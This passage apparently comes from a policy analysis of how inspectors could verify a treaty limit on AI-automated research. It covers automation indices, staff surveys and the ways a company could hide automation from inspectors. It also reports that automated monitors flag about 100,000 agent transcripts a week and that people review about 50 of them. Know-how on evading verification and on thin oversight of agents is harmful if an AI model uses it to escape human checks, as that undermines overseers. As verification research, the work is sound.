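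- AL4, "AI leads": AI completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.
- AL5: AI works with full autonomy.

AL1 and AL2 cover lighter assistance. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of work that AI leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no category of work in which AI was fully autonomous.

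The index comes closer to what a treaty would limit than any count of code or models, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A foreign government would want human inspectors to rate a random sample of the same tasks and compare the results. It would also want to know whether the rating model had changed between February and August, since a model that gives higher ratings could raise the share even if the work stayed the same.

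An average can also hide the most important case. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI may already lead every task in one line of research while people take part in most work elsewhere. If that line made up 2 per cent of the total, it would hardly affect the index. They propose that companies report the level of automation for each type of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every step.

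AI's share of a company's work can rise even if people do as much as before. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objected that measures of this share ignore how AI changes the work a company takes on. Suppose people at a company complete 100 tasks a week, and then AI agents start doing 300 more that nobody had thought worth the effort. AI would then do 75 per cent of the tasks without having replaced anyone. Comparing staff numbers with output would help here, because if the extra tasks were worthless, they would add nothing to the company's results.

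### Asking staff and recording their time

Surveys are another way to estimate how much AI contributes. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and how their work has changed. These surveys are cheap and reveal few secrets, but the answers are subjective. People may also stop reporting time saved on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

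Anthropic's surveys give some idea of how unreliable the answers are. According to gentic.news, 130 research staff estimated in March 2026 that a new model let them produce about four times as much (the median answer). By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12, according to The Indian Express. With a at 0.5 in the equation above, a twelvefold rise in effective staff would multiply output by about 3.5. This is well above the 1.9 that METR measured, though the newest model had been available for only part of the period. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

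Time records would be harder to distort. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen and reports the hours spent designing experiments, writing code, directing agents and reviewing their output. If the share of researchers' time spent designing experiments fell from 60 per cent one year to 5 per cent the next, while the number of experiments grew, someone or something else must have designed most of them. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and staff might object to an employer, let alone a foreign government, watching their screens.

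Chan and colleagues would also track the share of research spending that goes to computing rather than people. This measure requires no exponents, and auditors could calculate it from a company's accounts. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive, or if the company started training larger models with the same staff.

### Innocent explanations

A new research method can raise output without any extra people. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The jump was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, but AI still led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's work in February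 2026, almost two years later. In 2024, an inspector who looked only at staff numbers and output might have wrongly accused the whole industry of automating its research.

Companies can also raise their output by copying each other's methods. If one laboratory publishes a way to train models with half the computing, its competitors can adopt it within weeks without hiring anyone. An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing laboratories. If output grew by a factor of 4 at the suspect laboratory and 3 at similar ones with the same growth in staff and computing, only a factor of 1.33 would be specific to the suspect. But if all the laboratories were automating at the same pace, this correction would also remove the effect of automation.

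Better tools are harder to classify, because many of them are AI. METR's interviewees said Anthropic's research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. A laboratory can therefore double its pace while people still direct the work. A treaty that banned only research without human direction would permit this speedup, but the speedup would show up in A just as a violation would.

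### Ways to hide the gap

**Idle researchers.** A company could keep people on the payroll after agents had taken over their work, to make its output per person look normal. In the example with both exponents at 0.5, the company would need about 740 researchers instead of 260 to reduce the unexplained factor from 2.0 to 1.2. At $500,000 each, the extra 480 would cost $240 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford. But they would all know they had little to do. If each had a 1 per cent chance of telling inspectors in a given year, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one would do so that year.

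**Staff in affiliates.** A violator has reason to overstate its research staff, because a smaller staff makes its output look more suspicious. If its output seemed to require 800 more researchers than it employed, it could tell inspectors that they worked for a university partner or a contractor abroad. Inspectors would need to see the partner's payroll and meet some of the people on it. They should do this before accusing anyone, because an honest company that used many contractors would look automated if they counted only its own employees.

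**Withholding results** is probably the easiest way to hide automation, and companies already hold back models for ordinary commercial and safety reasons. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The company's official account could also mislead an outsider. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

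A treaty could require companies to declare every large model when its training ends, whether or not they plan to release it, and to let inspectors test it. Computing records would help inspectors find undeclared models, since training one uses thousands of chips for weeks. Secret improvements to algorithms would be much harder to find, because a company could save them for a later model.

### From a gap to an inspection

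Comparing staff numbers with research output is more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving whether a company complied. A large gap could mean that AI directed the research, but a new method, extra computing or permitted assistance could also produce one. A large company could also break the rules without showing a gap, because one small automated project might add little to its total output.

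Suppose, for illustration, that a Verifier investigates whenever the unexplained factor exceeds 2, and that this happens at 70 per cent of laboratories that break the rule and 20 per cent of those that keep it. If 5 per cent of laboratories break it, the chance that one with such a gap is a violator is

(0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 16 per cent

A gap between staff numbers and research output would justify a round of interviews, although about five in six of the laboratories with such a gap would be innocent. It would not justify an attack, so a treaty should treat it like a single uncorroborated report, as grounds for an inspection only.

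The parties could agree on the measures, the exponents and the threshold when they sign. The exponents would probably be wrong, but agreeing on them in advance would prevent a company from arguing for more convenient ones after seeing the result. A gap above the threshold could automatically trigger extra interviews, without using up one of the year's challenge inspections or requiring an accusation. Inspectors could then ask specific questions, such as who did the work behind the fastest-growing results.

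The two sides might interpret even good data differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had private data and no reason to want Anthropic to fail. Rival governments would be less likely to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

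### Could people have approved it all?

Staff numbers can provide much stronger evidence against a specific claim about human approval. Suppose a company declares that a named person reads the plan for every large experiment, and its logs show 10,000 such experiments a week. If reading a plan takes at least half an hour, the company needs 5,000 hours of reading a week, or 125 people working full time. If it has 20 approvers, its declaration is false. This calculation requires only the number of plans, the number of approvers and the shortest time in which anyone could read a plan, so there is no need to estimate exponents or measure research quality.

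Published figures on safety monitoring show how large such a mismatch can become. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week on its most-used internal platform, which is one or two in every thousand. People review about 50, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. Anthropic doesn't claim that people read them all, so this isn't a violation, but a company that claimed this could not defend the claim with a staff of that size.

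A violator could respond by hiring enough approvers to make the numbers plausible. The Verifier would then have to question the approvers to find out whether they read the plans or merely signed them.
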